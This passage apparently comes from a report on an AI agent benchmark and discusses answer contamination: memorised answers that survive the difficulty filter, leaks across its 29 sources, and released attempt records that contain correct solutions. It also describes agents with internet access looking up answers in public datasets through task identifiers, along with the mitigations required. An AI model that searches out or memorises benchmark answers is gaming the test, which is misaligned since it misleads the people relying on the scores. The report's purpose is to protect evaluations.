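The difficulty filter gives some accidental protection against memorised answers. It would have removed a task if at least two of the three filter models had memorised the answer well enough to pass every time. But a task that only one of them had memorised could stay, because the filter allowed six successes in 18 attempts. Contestants with different training data may also have memorised other answers, and any later model may have seen more of them.

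Harbor-Index draws on 29 sources, which limits the damage from any one leak. Humanity's Last Exam supplies the most tasks, with eight, and leaking all eight answers could raise a score by at most 10 points. But the six-task gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is small enough that a few leaked answers could affect which model leads.

Answers can also leak through search during a task. Shi and colleagues warn that an agent with open internet access can look up the answer in the public dataset if the instructions contain the task's original identifier. They require adapters with this weakness to restrict the network, hide the identifier or isolate the grader. Restricting the network isn't an option for web research tasks such as WideSearch's.

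The project's makers used Hugging Face to release nearly 800,000 recorded attempts from the large evaluation, including the agents' steps and the graders' output. They also publish attempts at the final 82 tasks on their own site. Other researchers can use these records to check the results and find more broken tasks. But some records contain correct solutions, which future models could train on and search agents could find.
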